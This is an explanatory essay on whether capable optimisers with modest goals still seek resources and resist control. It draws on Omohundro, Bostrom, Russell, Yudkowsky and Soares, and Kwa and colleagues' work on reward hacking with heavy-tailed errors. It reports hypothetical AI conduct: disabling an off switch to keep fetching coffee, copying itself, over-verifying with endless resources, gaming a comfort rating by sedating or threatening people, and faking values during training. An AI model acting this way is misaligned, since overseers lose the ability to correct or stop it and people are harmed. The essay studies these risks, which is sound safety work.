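# Whether capable optimisers given modest goals still behave dangerously

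## What makes a goal modest and an optimiser capable

An optimiser is a system that searches among possible actions for those that score well by some goal. Modest goals are those that take very little to achieve, such as one cup of coffee, a few paperclips or a comfortable life. People with such goals seldom threaten anybody. For nearly two decades, some AI safety researchers have argued that the same isn't true of very capable machines, and others have disputed their arguments.

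A standard illustration comes from Disney's *Fantasia*, where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. The broom fills it, then keeps fetching water until the workshop floods, and Mickey cannot make it stop. Soares (2017), then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, retold the story as software in a talk at Google, *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*. In his version, Mickey writes a scoring rule that counts a full cauldron as success. One routine predicts the score each of the broom's possible actions would lead to, and another searches those actions for as long as time allows and returns one with a high predicted score.

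The program does not reward extra buckets, but Soares gives two reasons why it still causes a flood. The scoring rule leaves out everything else Mickey cares about, such as a dry floor. And the broom's estimated probability that the cauldron is full never quite reaches 1, so another bucket always raises its expected score slightly. The story raises the question of whether a modest goal helps keep a capable optimiser harmless, and whether that protection lasts as the optimiser becomes more capable.

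### Goals, utilities and choices

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) counts a system as intelligent if it tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The definition applies whether the system runs on neural networks or theorem provers. Words such as "prefers" and "wants" describe which options the system picks, without implying that it has feelings.

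An agent's goals can conflict, as when Omohundro's example robot has to choose between playing chess and playing checkers. Economists handle such conflicts with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Since actions rarely have certain results, the agent compares their expected utilities. To calculate an action's expected utility, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility. A satisficer accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a set threshold. An agent has bounded utility if its utility cannot rise above a fixed ceiling, however good the outcome.

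These definitions sound closer together than they are. Under Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a reader proposed a choice that pulls them apart. One option yields 20 paperclips for certain. The other yields a vast number with a probability of 90%, and none at all otherwise. Let the vast number be a million, and let *n* stand for the number of paperclips:

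| Agent | Expected utility of the sure 20 | Expected utility of the gamble | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximiser, utility *n* | 20 | 900,000 | Gamble |
| Satisficer, utility *n*, threshold 9 | 20 | 900,000 | Either |
| Maximiser, utility *n* up to a cap of 9 | 9 | 8.1 | Sure 20 |
| Maximiser, utility *n*/(*n* + 1) | 0.952 | 0.900 | Sure 20 |
| Maximiser, utility √*n* | 4.47 | 900 | Gamble |

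In the satisficer's row, both options meet the threshold, so the definition of a satisficer doesn't determine which one it chooses. Something else has to break the tie, and one commenter on Armstrong's post remarked that a satisficer might be safe or unsafe depending on what that is.

A satisficer's threshold applies to the average over all outcomes, while a capped maximiser's cap applies to each outcome separately, though people often treat the two as the same agent. Another of the comments illustrates the difference with a gamble that has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ probability of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. The expected number is 10, which clears the satisficer's threshold of 9, so the satisficer may accept the gamble even though it will almost surely end up with nothing. The capped maximiser counts at most 9 paperclips in any outcome, so it values the gamble at 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and refuses it.

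The agent with a cap of 9 has what this literature would call a satiable goal, because a finite amount of resources can meet it in full and more adds nothing. Bounded utility does not guarantee a satiable goal. The utility of the agent with *n*/(*n* + 1) never reaches 1, but each extra paperclip raises it slightly, so the agent always has a reason to make another.

The square-root agent is risk-averse about resources, meaning that it values each additional unit less than the one before, so it tends to prefer small, safe gains. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, propose training AI systems to be risk-averse in this way. Such an AI would take a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble is worth $50 on average. The square-root agent would also take the $40, which it values at 6.3, compared with 5 for the gamble. It still takes the paperclip gamble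 because the prize is so large. Risk aversion comes in degrees, and a mildly risk-averse agent will gamble if the prize is large enough.

To justify modelling a capable system as a maximiser, Omohundro relies on a theorem that goes back to John von Neumann's work in the 1940s. On his reading, an agent that does not behave as if it maximised expected utility can lose resources without gaining anything. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, paying for each trip and never ending up better off. Omohundro expects that a system able to examine and rewrite itself will remove such flaws.

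Bostrom (2012) is more guarded in *The Superintelligent Will*, arguing that an agent that expects nobody to try to exploit it loses little by holding some incoherent beliefs and may save effort. The maximiser is therefore an idealisation, and it is unclear how closely a real system would match it. Coherence also does not require an ambitious goal, since the agent with a cap of 9 is as coherent as the one with no cap.

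### Six kinds of modesty

"Modest" runs together several different limits. A goal can have one of them and lack all the others.

| What is limited | Everyday example | What the limit leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount | Buying six eggs, when a seventh is of no use | How much to spend on getting the six, and on making sure of them |
| Scope | Keeping one garden free of weeds | What to do outside the garden for the garden's sake |
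| Duration | Minding a shop until it closes at six | What to do before six, including things whose effects last past six |
| Effort | Giving a messy kitchen ten minutes | How much can happen in ten minutes |
| Certainty | Checking once that the front door is locked, then going to bed | Which of the many ways of becoming sure enough to use |
| Appetite for risk | Taking a salary over a larger commission that may never come | How much to take when the gains are safe |

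The trouble with a modest goal usually starts with what it leaves unrestricted. A goal limited in scope, for example, restricts which outcomes count but not where the agent may act to bring them about. Bostrom describes a superintelligence that cares only about what happens in one small volume of space, such as its home planet. He argues that it would still have reason to gather resources from far outside that volume, to build computers that work out better uses of the planet or defences to surround it.

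A different weakness of limits on effort is that a more capable system can do more with the same amount of effort. Under the same ten-minute limit, a tired person working in a kitchen cannot do much harm, but a system that can write software and place orders thousands of times faster than a person might.

Mickey presumably wanted several of these limits at once. In Soares's account, Mickey wanted the cauldron full, but he also wanted the broom to "not try too hard" and to avoid absurd strategies with large side effects. His scoring rule included only the limit on amount.

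### A limited task is not a limited motivation

A task is what someone asks a system to do, and a motivation is what the system's choices serve. A short, small task can serve a motivation that has no end. A courier might work an afternoon round that ends at five to pay this week's rent, or to save for a business she means to expand for thirty years, and the round would look the same either way.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a chess robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. Each game is a limited task, played on sixty-four squares and finished in a few hours, but the goal of winning as many as possible is open-ended. More computing power would help the robot win more games, as would money for chess books and tutors, and being unplugged would prevent it from winning any more.

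The gap can also arise inside a system. Soares imagines one whose overall goal is limited but which contains a subprocess that maximises something else, such as efficient use of memory. If the developers cannot tell whether any part of the system is an open-ended optimiser, a modest top-level goal may matter little. He also expects that a system shaped from the outside by training will end up with a goal that matches the developers' goal during training but departs from it when new options appear. A developer who trains a system on thousands of small tasks has therefore not directly chosen its motivation.

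For the same reason, good behaviour on a limited task is weak evidence. Bostrom's example is an agent whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. In some circumstances, the best way for it to get more decimals is to promote human welfare and behave as its makers intended. If it comes to expect more decimals from destroying humanity, its behaviour changes at once, even though its goal stays the same. The example shows that such an agent is possible, but not how often training would produce one.

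### Two senses of capability

Capability is how well a system can bring about the outcomes it aims at, across many situations. It is separate from what those outcomes are. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that a system's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be. If that is right, a superintelligence could have filling a cauldron as its only final goal. Soares makes the same point about the broom, which would not abandon its task as too trivial, because getting better at finding high-scoring actions does not change the rule that scores them.

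"Capable" can refer to two abilities, which bear on modest goals differently. The first is getting more from given resources. Omohundro classes this under efficiency and notes that an improvement such as a better chess algorithm takes a one-time effort and benefits the system for the rest of its life. The second is obtaining resources with less effort, whether by trade and exploration or by theft and manipulation. Bostrom similarly distinguishes better technology for turning inputs into valued outputs from the acquisition of the inputs themselves.

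The first ability ought to be reassuring when the goal is satiable. An agent that learns to get twice the use from each kilogram of steel can make its paperclips with half the steel, so it needs less from the world.

The second ability has the opposite effect. Suppose each further unit of some resource is worth half as much to an agent as the one before, starting at 1. If the agent must give up 0.1 in value to get each unit, it stops after four. If it must give up only 0.001, it stops after ten. If it gives up nothing, it has no reason to stop. Reducing what the agent gives up per unit from 0.1 to 0.001 less than triples the amount it takes, so making units easier to get need not lead the agent to take a large amount when their value falls this steeply. The dangerous case is when what the agent gives up per unit falls to zero, or falls faster than the unit's value.

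Bostrom thinks that case is realistic for a mature superintelligence. It could obtain a large part of the reachable universe by building one self-reproducing space probe, so even resources of quite marginal use would be worth collecting. He adds that better technology also creates uses for resources, such as backup systems and perimeter defences, so the first ability may not reduce demand after all. But he says expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that lack easy ways to acquire resources or that face rivals of similar power.

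### Different goals, same means

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with many different final goals have reason to seek the same means. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the best-known example in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016). A robot whose sole directive is to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, even if nobody programmed it to want to survive, because it can't fetch coffee once it is switched off. *The Off-Switch Game*, which Russell co-wrote, sets this reasoning against the view that an AI would have no reason to resist shutdown unless its makers had explicitly built in self-preservation. Bostrom extends the list of common means to keeping one's goals intact, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to the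 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares these means to fuel, which almost all drivers have to stop for, wherever they are going.

The coffee robot's goal is only to get one cup of coffee soon, yet it still has an incentive to stay switched on. It may not act on that incentive, because other terms in its utility function can outweigh it, and interfering with the switch may lose more utility than it gains. Whether such incentives extend to seizing power is much more contested.

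### From satisficing to thirty-two paperclips

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, introduced the term "satisficing" in 1956 to describe how people and organisations make decisions. He argued that they lack the information and computing power to find the best option, so they search until something meets their standard and then stop. AI safety researchers later asked whether designers could make a very capable system satisfice on purpose. This is a harder question, because such a system does not have the limits that make people stop. Armstrong was pessimistic, arguing in his post that a satisficer that can modify itself might find that turning into a maximiser is an easy way to reach its threshold.

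A different worry, that machines will do exactly what their instructions specify, is about as old. In a 1960 passage that Russell's article quotes, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really desire. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, applied the worry to goals that look harmless. He argued that advanced systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. He opens the published version, Omohundro (2008), by asking whether building a chess-playing robot could do any harm, and answers that without special precautions the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines and copy itself.

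The goal of Omohundro's chess robot is modest only in its subject matter, however, because there is always another game to win. A sceptic could reply that the problem is the phrase "as many as possible", and that a fixed number would solve it. Bostrom addressed that reply in a footnote about an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. Having made them, an agent that maximises expected utility could use spare resources to keep checking that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. It would keep acquiring resources for this as long as doing so had no relevant downside and no alternative offered higher expected utility.

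His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much wider audience. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, summarises the argument using ten paperclips instead of 32. The book calls the outcome "infrastructure profusion", meaning that an AI turns most available resources into equipment that serves its goal, at humanity's expense, however few paperclips the goal requires.

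## Comfort as people seek it and as a strong optimiser would

A person who needed ten paperclips would buy a box and stop there. People who want a comfortable life usually cause others just as little trouble, for at least six possible reasons. They may reach a point where they have enough. They have other wants, which compete for the same time and money. They find effort unpleasant. They couldn't seize much if they tried, they would expect punishment for trying, and most of them care about the people they would hurt. Satiation and moral concern are part of what a person wants, so a designer might hope to copy them into a machine. But limited ability and fear of punishment come from being one weak individual among many, and a far more capable system may have neither.

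### Having enough

Satiation seems the restraint most likely to hold as an agent becomes more capable, because an agent that has enough has no use for more, even if more is easy to get. It is less clear whether people work this way.

Psychologists have asked whether happiness stops rising above a certain income. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported no further gain above about $75,000 a year. They used a Gallup survey that asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether the person had felt worried for much of it. But in 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that average happiness kept rising with the logarithm of income, well past $200,000. His participants' phones prompted them, typically three times a day for several weeks, to rate how they felt at that moment on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good".

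The two sides then worked together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator, to reanalyse Killingsworth's 1,725,994 reports from 33,391 employed US adults. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) found both patterns. Among the least happy 15 to 20% of people, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then levelled off. At the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope against log income fell from 1.90 below $100,000 to a statistically insignificant 0.34 above it. At the 30th percentile it barely changed, from 1.33 to 1.21, and among the happiest people the rise became steeper.

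That is weak support for satiation. The levelling-off appeared only in an unhappy minority, and the researchers suggest it happened because money doesn't relieve heartbreak, bereavement or clinical depression. If so, those people still wanted more comfort but couldn't get it by having more money.

For everyone else, a logarithmic rise means that each doubling of income adds about the same amount of happiness, so each extra dollar adds less than the last but always adds something. Median happiness was only about five points higher on a 100-point scale at a household income of $250,000 than at $15,000. That range is roughly four doublings, so at the same rate another five points would take an income of about $4 million. The correlation between happiness and log income was only 0.09. These figures compare different people, so they don't show that money causes happiness.

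Happiness doesn't obviously level off among the wealthy, either. Killingsworth's follow-up, *Money and Happiness* (2024), compared 33,269 Americans of diverse incomes with two wealthy samples, of 49 and 2,129 people, and found the wealthy substantially happier. *The Happiness of Millionaires*, by Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, studied two samples of more than four thousand millionaires. Only those with more than about $8 million to $10 million were happier than the less wealthy millionaires, and only modestly.

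Happiness is a poor guide to wanting, though, because someone might be happier with more and still not bother to pursue it. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked about wants directly by having 7,860 people imagine their absolutely ideal life and then choose a prize in a hypothetical lottery. The prizes ranged from $10,000 to $100 billion, each ten times the last. All had the same chance of winning, so a person with unlimited wants should always choose the largest. Between 8% and 39% of people did so, depending on the country, according to an article by the researchers that ZME Science republished. In 86% of the countries, according to the University of Exeter, most people thought $10 million or less would be enough.

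This is the best evidence here that many people's wants have a limit, because participants could ask for more without giving anything up. The evidence is weaker because nobody received any money, and because the question was about a person's own ideal life, which leaves out anything they might want for the rest of the world. The minority with unlimited wants also matters, because if between 8% and 39% of capable agents were like them, it would be little comfort that the rest could be satisfied.

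### What lottery winners do with the money

Real lotteries show what people do when they receive resources without effort. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, used US tax records to follow 90,731 people of working age who had won at least $30,000. They compared each year's winners, before and after the win, with people who would win later. Winning reduced people's earnings by about $3,800 a year, or 11%. For every extra $100 of wealth, households cut their yearly earnings by $2.30 on average. The cut was $1.30 in the poorest quarter of households and $3.10 in the richest.

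Swedish lottery winners cut back less on work. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, compared players with the same chance of each prize, so only luck determined how much each won. Their sample had 247,425 observations. A prize of a million kronor, then about $140,000, lowered yearly earnings by about 11,000 kronor, or 5.5% of the average, and the effect lasted more than ten years. Furaker and Hedenus (2009), in *Gambling Windfall Decisions*, found that fewer than 12% of the winners studied had quit their jobs. About 62% had kept working without taking full-time unpaid leave or shortening their hours.

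American winners bought more free time and more goods, as people do when they want more of both, which suggests that satiation doesn't explain the drop in their earnings. For each extra dollar of unearned income, a household earned about 50 cents less, paid about 10 cents less tax on its labour and consumed about 60 cents more. Richer households put more of the money into free time, which may mean that their appetite for goods was weakening. The median win added only about $44,000 to a person's wealth, so we can learn little from these data about someone who could have nearly anything.

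### Wants that compete, and the chimpanzees' habitat

The lottery winners' trade between goods and free time illustrates how competing wants restrain people. They can't spend the same hour at work and in the garden, and nobody can pursue one want very far without giving up some of another. This restraint holds only while time and money are scarce. An agent that can run many copies of itself, or that gets resources almost for nothing, has much less need to choose.

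For such an agent, having many wants might even make things worse, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Can the AI be satisfied*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People's want for air can be satisfied. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough air don't stockpile oxygen canisters. Their wants for wealth, acclaim or a better world are harder to satisfy. An agent with even one want that can't be satisfied can't be satisfied overall. If an AI had twenty separate wants, each with an independent 90% chance of being satiable, the chance that all twenty were satiable would be only 12%.

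Their example of what follows is the chimpanzee. Both species of chimpanzee are endangered, although many people care about them and work to protect them. Hardly anyone wants chimpanzees gone, but people want land and timber, and enough of them care so little about chimpanzees, relative to their other priorities, that the habitat disappears as a side effect. Humans already have plenty of space, but this doesn't protect the chimpanzees, because people can keep the land they have and take the chimpanzees' land too.

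The case shows that ordinary wants, backed by much greater ability, can ruin a weaker species without any hostility. It is poorer evidence about a single agent with one small goal, because the pressure on the forests comes from a very large number of people, whose modest wants add up to a large demand. The comparison therefore fits a world with a great many AI systems, or one system with a great many goals, better than it fits one machine with the goal of getting ten paperclips.

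### The genie and the limits of laziness

In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a conversation they have had more than once with people who insist they have no large ambitions. They ask the person to imagine a lamp with a friendly genie inside. The genie reliably grants what the person really wants, and it first lists every unforeseen side effect, starting with the ones the person would mind most. Yudkowsky and Soares then ask whether someone could talk the person into considering a wish to wipe out malaria.

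They expect that many people would be open to ending malaria if it took little effort, and conclude that being lazy is different from being easily satisfied. Such a person wanted a world without malaria all along, but acting on that want took too much effort. On this account, a quiet life reflects how hard it is to act on one's goals as well as what those goals are, and greater capability makes acting on them easier.

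The test is a prompt for discussion, not an experiment, and the genie removes the effort, the risk of failure and the harm to others all at once. A person who would wish malaria away might still refuse to take over a government to get rid of it. But the test does undermine the inference that an agent which has never attempted anything large wants nothing large.

Effort is the weakest of the six restraints for a machine, because a more capable agent gets more done with the same exertion. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a very lazy person might happily build a harder-working servant to do everything from then on. Developers also have commercial reasons not to make a lazy system. In their proposal *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill expect that developers can avoid giving AIs people's habit of working less as they get richer, and they count this as an advantage because it would keep the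 systems useful.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that a large international effort might deliberately train something that looks like laziness into an AI, but they predict that it would be a "surface patch" that a system capable of curing cancer would not keep. They argue that a rule for pushing the world in some direction is simpler and more stable than a rule for pushing a little, building nothing that pushes harder, and not trying too hard to get the amount exactly right. They say that past research on the problem has repeatedly taught this lesson. This is a judgement about what training tends to find, and other researchers interpret the same situation differently.

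### Moral concern

Greater capability doesn't directly reduce moral concern. If a system cares about people, getting better at planning gives it no reason to stop, and makes it better at helping them. But the system may not care about people at all, or its concern may be too weak to outweigh everything else it wants, just as some people's concern for chimpanzees hasn't stopped the loss of their forests.

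Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts is more hopeful about the first point. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), a list of gaps in the argument that AI threatens human existence, she notes that machine learning systems learn human faces so well that almost none of the faces they generate lack a nose. If they learn human values about as well, the result may be close enough to be fine, and it is hard to describe a small, realistic error in values that would be a disaster. She makes an exception for a system that only pretends to share its makers' values during training, since its real values could be almost anything.

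The genie test is complicated by the fact that people who wish malaria away do so out of moral concern. Caring about others rules out many ways of getting things done, but it also motivates some of people's largest projects. A comfort-seeker without that concern would be more callous but possibly less ambitious.

### Punishment, ability and the odds of success

By definition, limited ability stops being a safeguard as capability rises. People's limited ability also casts doubt on the other evidence that human comfort-seekers are harmless, because nearly all of it comes from people who could not have taken much even if they had wanted to.

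Fear of punishment also weakens as systems become more capable, though more gradually, because a system that can hide what it does, or that nobody could stop, has less to fear. Grace observes that human society relies heavily on this fear, and that even people with very bad intentions mostly avoid doing anything too objectionable because it isn't in their interest. She expects incentives to restrain a smaller range of motives in more capable creatures, but still some.

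Punishment restrains people so well partly because they are risk-averse. Thornley and MacAskill suggest in *Risk-Averse AIs* that risk aversion may explain much of why so few people try to seize power over everyone else. Someone with a comfortable life has a lot to lose and would enjoy a palace only somewhat more than a house.

An example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a person has $1 million. A failed attempt to seize power would leave her with $1,000, and a successful one would bring her $100 trillion. How likely would success have to be for her to prefer to try?

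| How she values wealth | Chance of success above which she tries |
| --- | --- |
| In proportion to the amount | About 1 in 100 million |
| By its logarithm | About 27% |
| With a ceiling: $1 million already gives 95% of all that wealth could give her, and $1,000 gives almost nothing | About 95% |

All three women would accept the $100 trillion as a gift, so none of them is satiated. The second and third stay at home because they have no realistic chance of success. This explanation fits the income data better than satiation does, since those data show gains that shrink steadily without reaching zero. However, a happiness rating is not the same as the value that guides someone's choices. The explanation also accounts for why unambitious people ask the genie for so much, since the genie offers the gain without risk.

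Briggs, Cesarini and colleagues (2023), in *Financial Windfalls, Portfolio Allocations, and Risk Preferences*, found that a $100,000 lottery windfall lowered the share of risky assets in Swedish households' portfolios by five percentage points. This is some direct evidence that greater wealth does not make people bolder with their savings. However, the share would also fall if winners left the cash in the bank, so the result may be weak evidence about their willingness to gamble.

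A risk-averse agent stays risk-averse as it becomes more capable, but its risk aversion gives less protection because its odds of success improve. If the third woman's chance of success rises from 1% to 90%, she still stays at home, but at 99% she tries. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that their proposal would not hold back an AI that was nearly certain of winning.

### A machine that maximises measured comfort

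People also differ from the agents in these arguments in that they mostly don't search very hard. Grace describes a range of systems that starts with an ordinary thermostat, followed by one with a better algorithm and then one that also opens and closes the windows. At the far end is a system that takes every well-priced opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, which might mean upgrading the house, funding research, influencing the culture or building a mining empire. She places humans not very far along this range and doubts that the market will push AI all the way to the end. She notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

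If she is right, a useful household machine might tidy the rooms and adjust the heating by something like a large set of reflexes, without ever looking for a strange new route to comfort. But if a developer does build a strong optimiser to make someone comfortable, the machine will need something to measure. It might use the kind of rating that Killingsworth's participants gave on their phones.

That rating is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what is wanted. Proxies can mislead even when nobody is trying to raise them. In the 2010 Gallup data, people with high incomes averaged 89% of a perfect score on the questions about positive feelings, so the scores couldn't separate contented people from delighted ones. Killingsworth and colleagues concluded that the survey had worked as a measure of unhappiness, and that Kahneman and Deaton had mistaken the top of the scale for the top of happiness.

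Matters can get worse once somebody aims at the score. Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The simplest version of it needs no cheating by anyone. Let each option open to the machine have a true value *V*, meaning how comfortable the person would really be, and let the machine see only a score *U*:

*U* = *V* + *X*

Here *X* is the error. Suppose *V* and *X* are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because they have the same distribution and count equally towards the score, each accounts for half of it on average. The expected true value of an option that scores *U* is therefore *U*/2, so an option that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2.

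Now let the machine search more options and take the one with the highest score:

| Options searched | Score of the winner | Its true value | True value if the machine could see *V* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

As the search grows, the average gap between the score and the true value widens from about 1.8 to 3.4, so anyone who believes the score will be increasingly disappointed. But the average true value also keeps rising. In this model, optimising an imperfect measure of comfort harder makes the person more comfortable on average, and an ordinary comfort-seeker's moderation would only forgo some of that comfort.

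### When large errors are common

The favourable result depends on the error being normally distributed, which makes very large errors extremely rare. Many real-world quantities have heavy tails, meaning the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

Suppose *V* has the same distribution as before, but the error is at least 1 and exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*². One option in a hundred then has an error above 10, and one in a million has an error above 1,000. True values as high as 5 turn up less than once in three million options, so almost every very high score comes from a huge error on an ordinary option. An option that scores 10 has an expected true value of about 0.3, and an option that scores 1,000 has one of about 0.003. A machine that searches a hundred options will typically find a top score near 10, and one that searches a million will typically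 find a top score near 1,000, so searching more leads it to a worse choice.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove this in general form in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). They examine the average true value of options that score above a threshold *t* as *t* rises without limit. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average falls to what it would be without selection. If the error has a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, the average grows without limit.

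Their main interest is in language models. Developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which responses people will prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. To keep the language model from exploiting errors in the reward model, developers penalise it for drifting away from its original behaviour. This penalty is a kind of instruction not to do anything too unusual. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become.

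With heavy-tailed errors the penalty can fail almost completely. In the example above, outputs with an error over 1,000 have a probability of one in a million. If the model produces them one time in a thousand instead, its average score rises by more than 1, and the KL divergence is only about 0.006. If it produces errors over a million one time in a million, its score rises by at least as much for a divergence of about 0.00001. Such a model would behave as before on nearly every occasion and get its high average from very rare, vastly overrated outputs, so it would be no more useful than before training. Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training must produce this result. They think it more likely that the score and the divergence would grow together, since other high-scoring solutions exist.

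The researchers tested whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors, using two models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores of the chat model's texts looked roughly normal. One of the tests on random tokens was ambiguous, and the rest suggested light tails. When the researchers searched for texts that the larger reward model would overrate, they found only modest rewards, on texts that the chat model would almost never write.

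That is reassuring about those two models, with some reservations. The researchers inferred the shape of the errors from the scores they measured. Larger systems, or systems whose rewards come from events in the world, might have heavier tails. The theorem that guarantees good results under light tails also requires the error to be independent of the true value, which the researchers doubt holds in practice. They cite 2023 experiments by Gao and colleagues in which a language model's true performance began to fall once training on an imperfect reward had moved it too far from where it started.

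A fall like that can't happen in the simple model with normal errors, and even the heavy-tailed model only brings the true value back to average. The person ends up worse off only if raising the score also lowers the true value. In the comfort example, a sedative would probably raise the rating on the phone, and so would a threat to anyone who gave a low one, but both would do so at the expense of what the rating was supposed to track.

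### Aiming at an ordinary level of comfort

One response is to stop asking for the maximum. People usually want to be comfortable enough, so the machine could aim for an ordinary rating, say 70 out of 100. In the model with normal errors, an option that scores 2 has an expected true value of 1 and an expected error of 1, whereas the highest-scoring of a million options has an expected error of 3.4. People also have experience of ordinary ratings. A 70 from someone at home with a book means roughly what it seems to mean, but nobody knows what a 99.99 engineered by a machine would mean. Several proposed designs build on the idea of aiming for an ordinary rating.

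Whether a limit on reward helps depends on whether it applies to each output or to the average. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe they describe, because no single output can then score enough to dominate the average. Limiting the average itself can instead encourage that catastrophe. Once the average is close to the limit, the model can improve only by reducing its KL penalty, and it does this best by behaving exactly as it did before training except for a few outputs that score far more than they deserve. The capped maximiser and the satisficer differed in the same way over the paperclip gamble with a tiny chance of a vast prize.

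Even with the limit in the right place, an ordinary target leaves much unspecified. A warm blanket and a mild sedative might both produce a 70, and a machine aiming only for that number has no reason to choose the blanket. The target also doesn't specify what the machine may do to other people along the way, how long the 70 has to last, or how sure of it the machine should try to be. In Grace's example, a system with the target of keeping one room at 68 degrees ends up with a mining empire because it keeps finding ways to make that temperature a little more reliable.

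## Why a goal that can be fully met may still call for endless resources

Keeping one room at 68 degrees takes only a heater and some insulation. The mining empire in Grace's example comes from what the system does once the room is warm. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, describe three ways this could happen: an agent may never be certain that it has succeeded, it may want to defend the result until the end of time, or it may have one preference that nothing can satisfy among many that are easy to satisfy. They imagine a superintelligence that wants only to paint a particular car red. It could still use extra energy to make sure the car was red and to build defences to stop anyone from ever painting it blue.

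If these arguments are right, giving an agent a satiable goal does not make the agent satiable. But they depend on several premises, the most important of which concerns the downsides to the agent of acquiring extra resources.

### The cauldron at 99.9%

The argument from uncertainty has four premises:

1. The agent maximises expected utility. If its goal can only succeed or fail, it therefore maximises the probability of success.
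2. That probability never reaches 1.
3. Some further use of resources would always raise it.
4. Those resources cost the agent nothing it cares about.

Together they imply that the agent never has a reason to stop. The broom in Soares's talk fits all four. It is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, but it has spare resources, so it keeps fetching water in case the cauldron leaks or "full" means slightly above the brim. Bostrom's paperclip-maker is in the same position, because it can never rule out that it hallucinated the paperclips. *Paperclips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this the over-verification problem.

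The first premise assumes that the agent keeps running and making choices after the cauldron looks full. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* accepts that systems that persistently pursue unbounded goals would favour acquiring resources, but treats persistence as a result of design choices, not a requirement of high capability. A program that exits when the water reaches the brim will not go on to guard against possible leaks. It will also miss a real leak, which is one reason a developer might not want it.

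The second and third premises do not distinguish checking from repairing. Suppose the broom is 99.9% confident that the cauldron is full and can look inside without ever making a mistake. In 999 cases out of 1,000 it finds the cauldron full and its confidence rises to 100%. In the remaining case its confidence falls to zero. Its average confidence is still 99.9%, so looking gains it nothing unless it can add water when the cauldron is short. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) relates the value of information to a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1966, which implies that free information never has negative value for a maximiser of expected utility. The value is zero when the agent would do the same thing whatever it found, so an agent has no reason to check a result that it can no longer change, however unsure it is.

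It is also not obvious that the probability can always go higher. Grace points out that some tasks leave little room to do better than people already do. No machine can beat the best human players at tic-tac-toe more often than they beat each other, and forks are already about 95% as good as they can be. The room for more certainty may sometimes run out too. If each check misses a fault one time in ten, independently of the others, ten checks will all miss it only once in ten billion. But if there is a one-in-a-million chance that something makes all the checks fail together, an eleventh check adds almost no certainty. A strong optimiser would then look for a different kind of check, so this weakens the third premise without refuting it.

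Ordinary computer arithmetic sets a limit too. A standard 64-bit number can't represent a probability that falls short of 1 by much less than 10⁻¹⁶, so a broom that stored its confidence that way would eventually calculate that another bucket would gain it nothing. This limit comes only from how the number is stored, and a programmer could remove it by storing the chance of failure instead.

### What happens when resources have a price

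The fourth premise is the easiest to overlook, because it enters Soares's story only as resources "lying around". A toy model shows how much depends on it. The model is purely an illustration, with no published source behind it. Let success be worth 1 to the agent and failure 0. If the agent uses *r* units of resources, it succeeds with probability

1 − e^(−*kr*)

where *k* is its efficiency. Each unit costs it *c* in utility, so it maximises

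1 − e^(−*kr*) − *cr*

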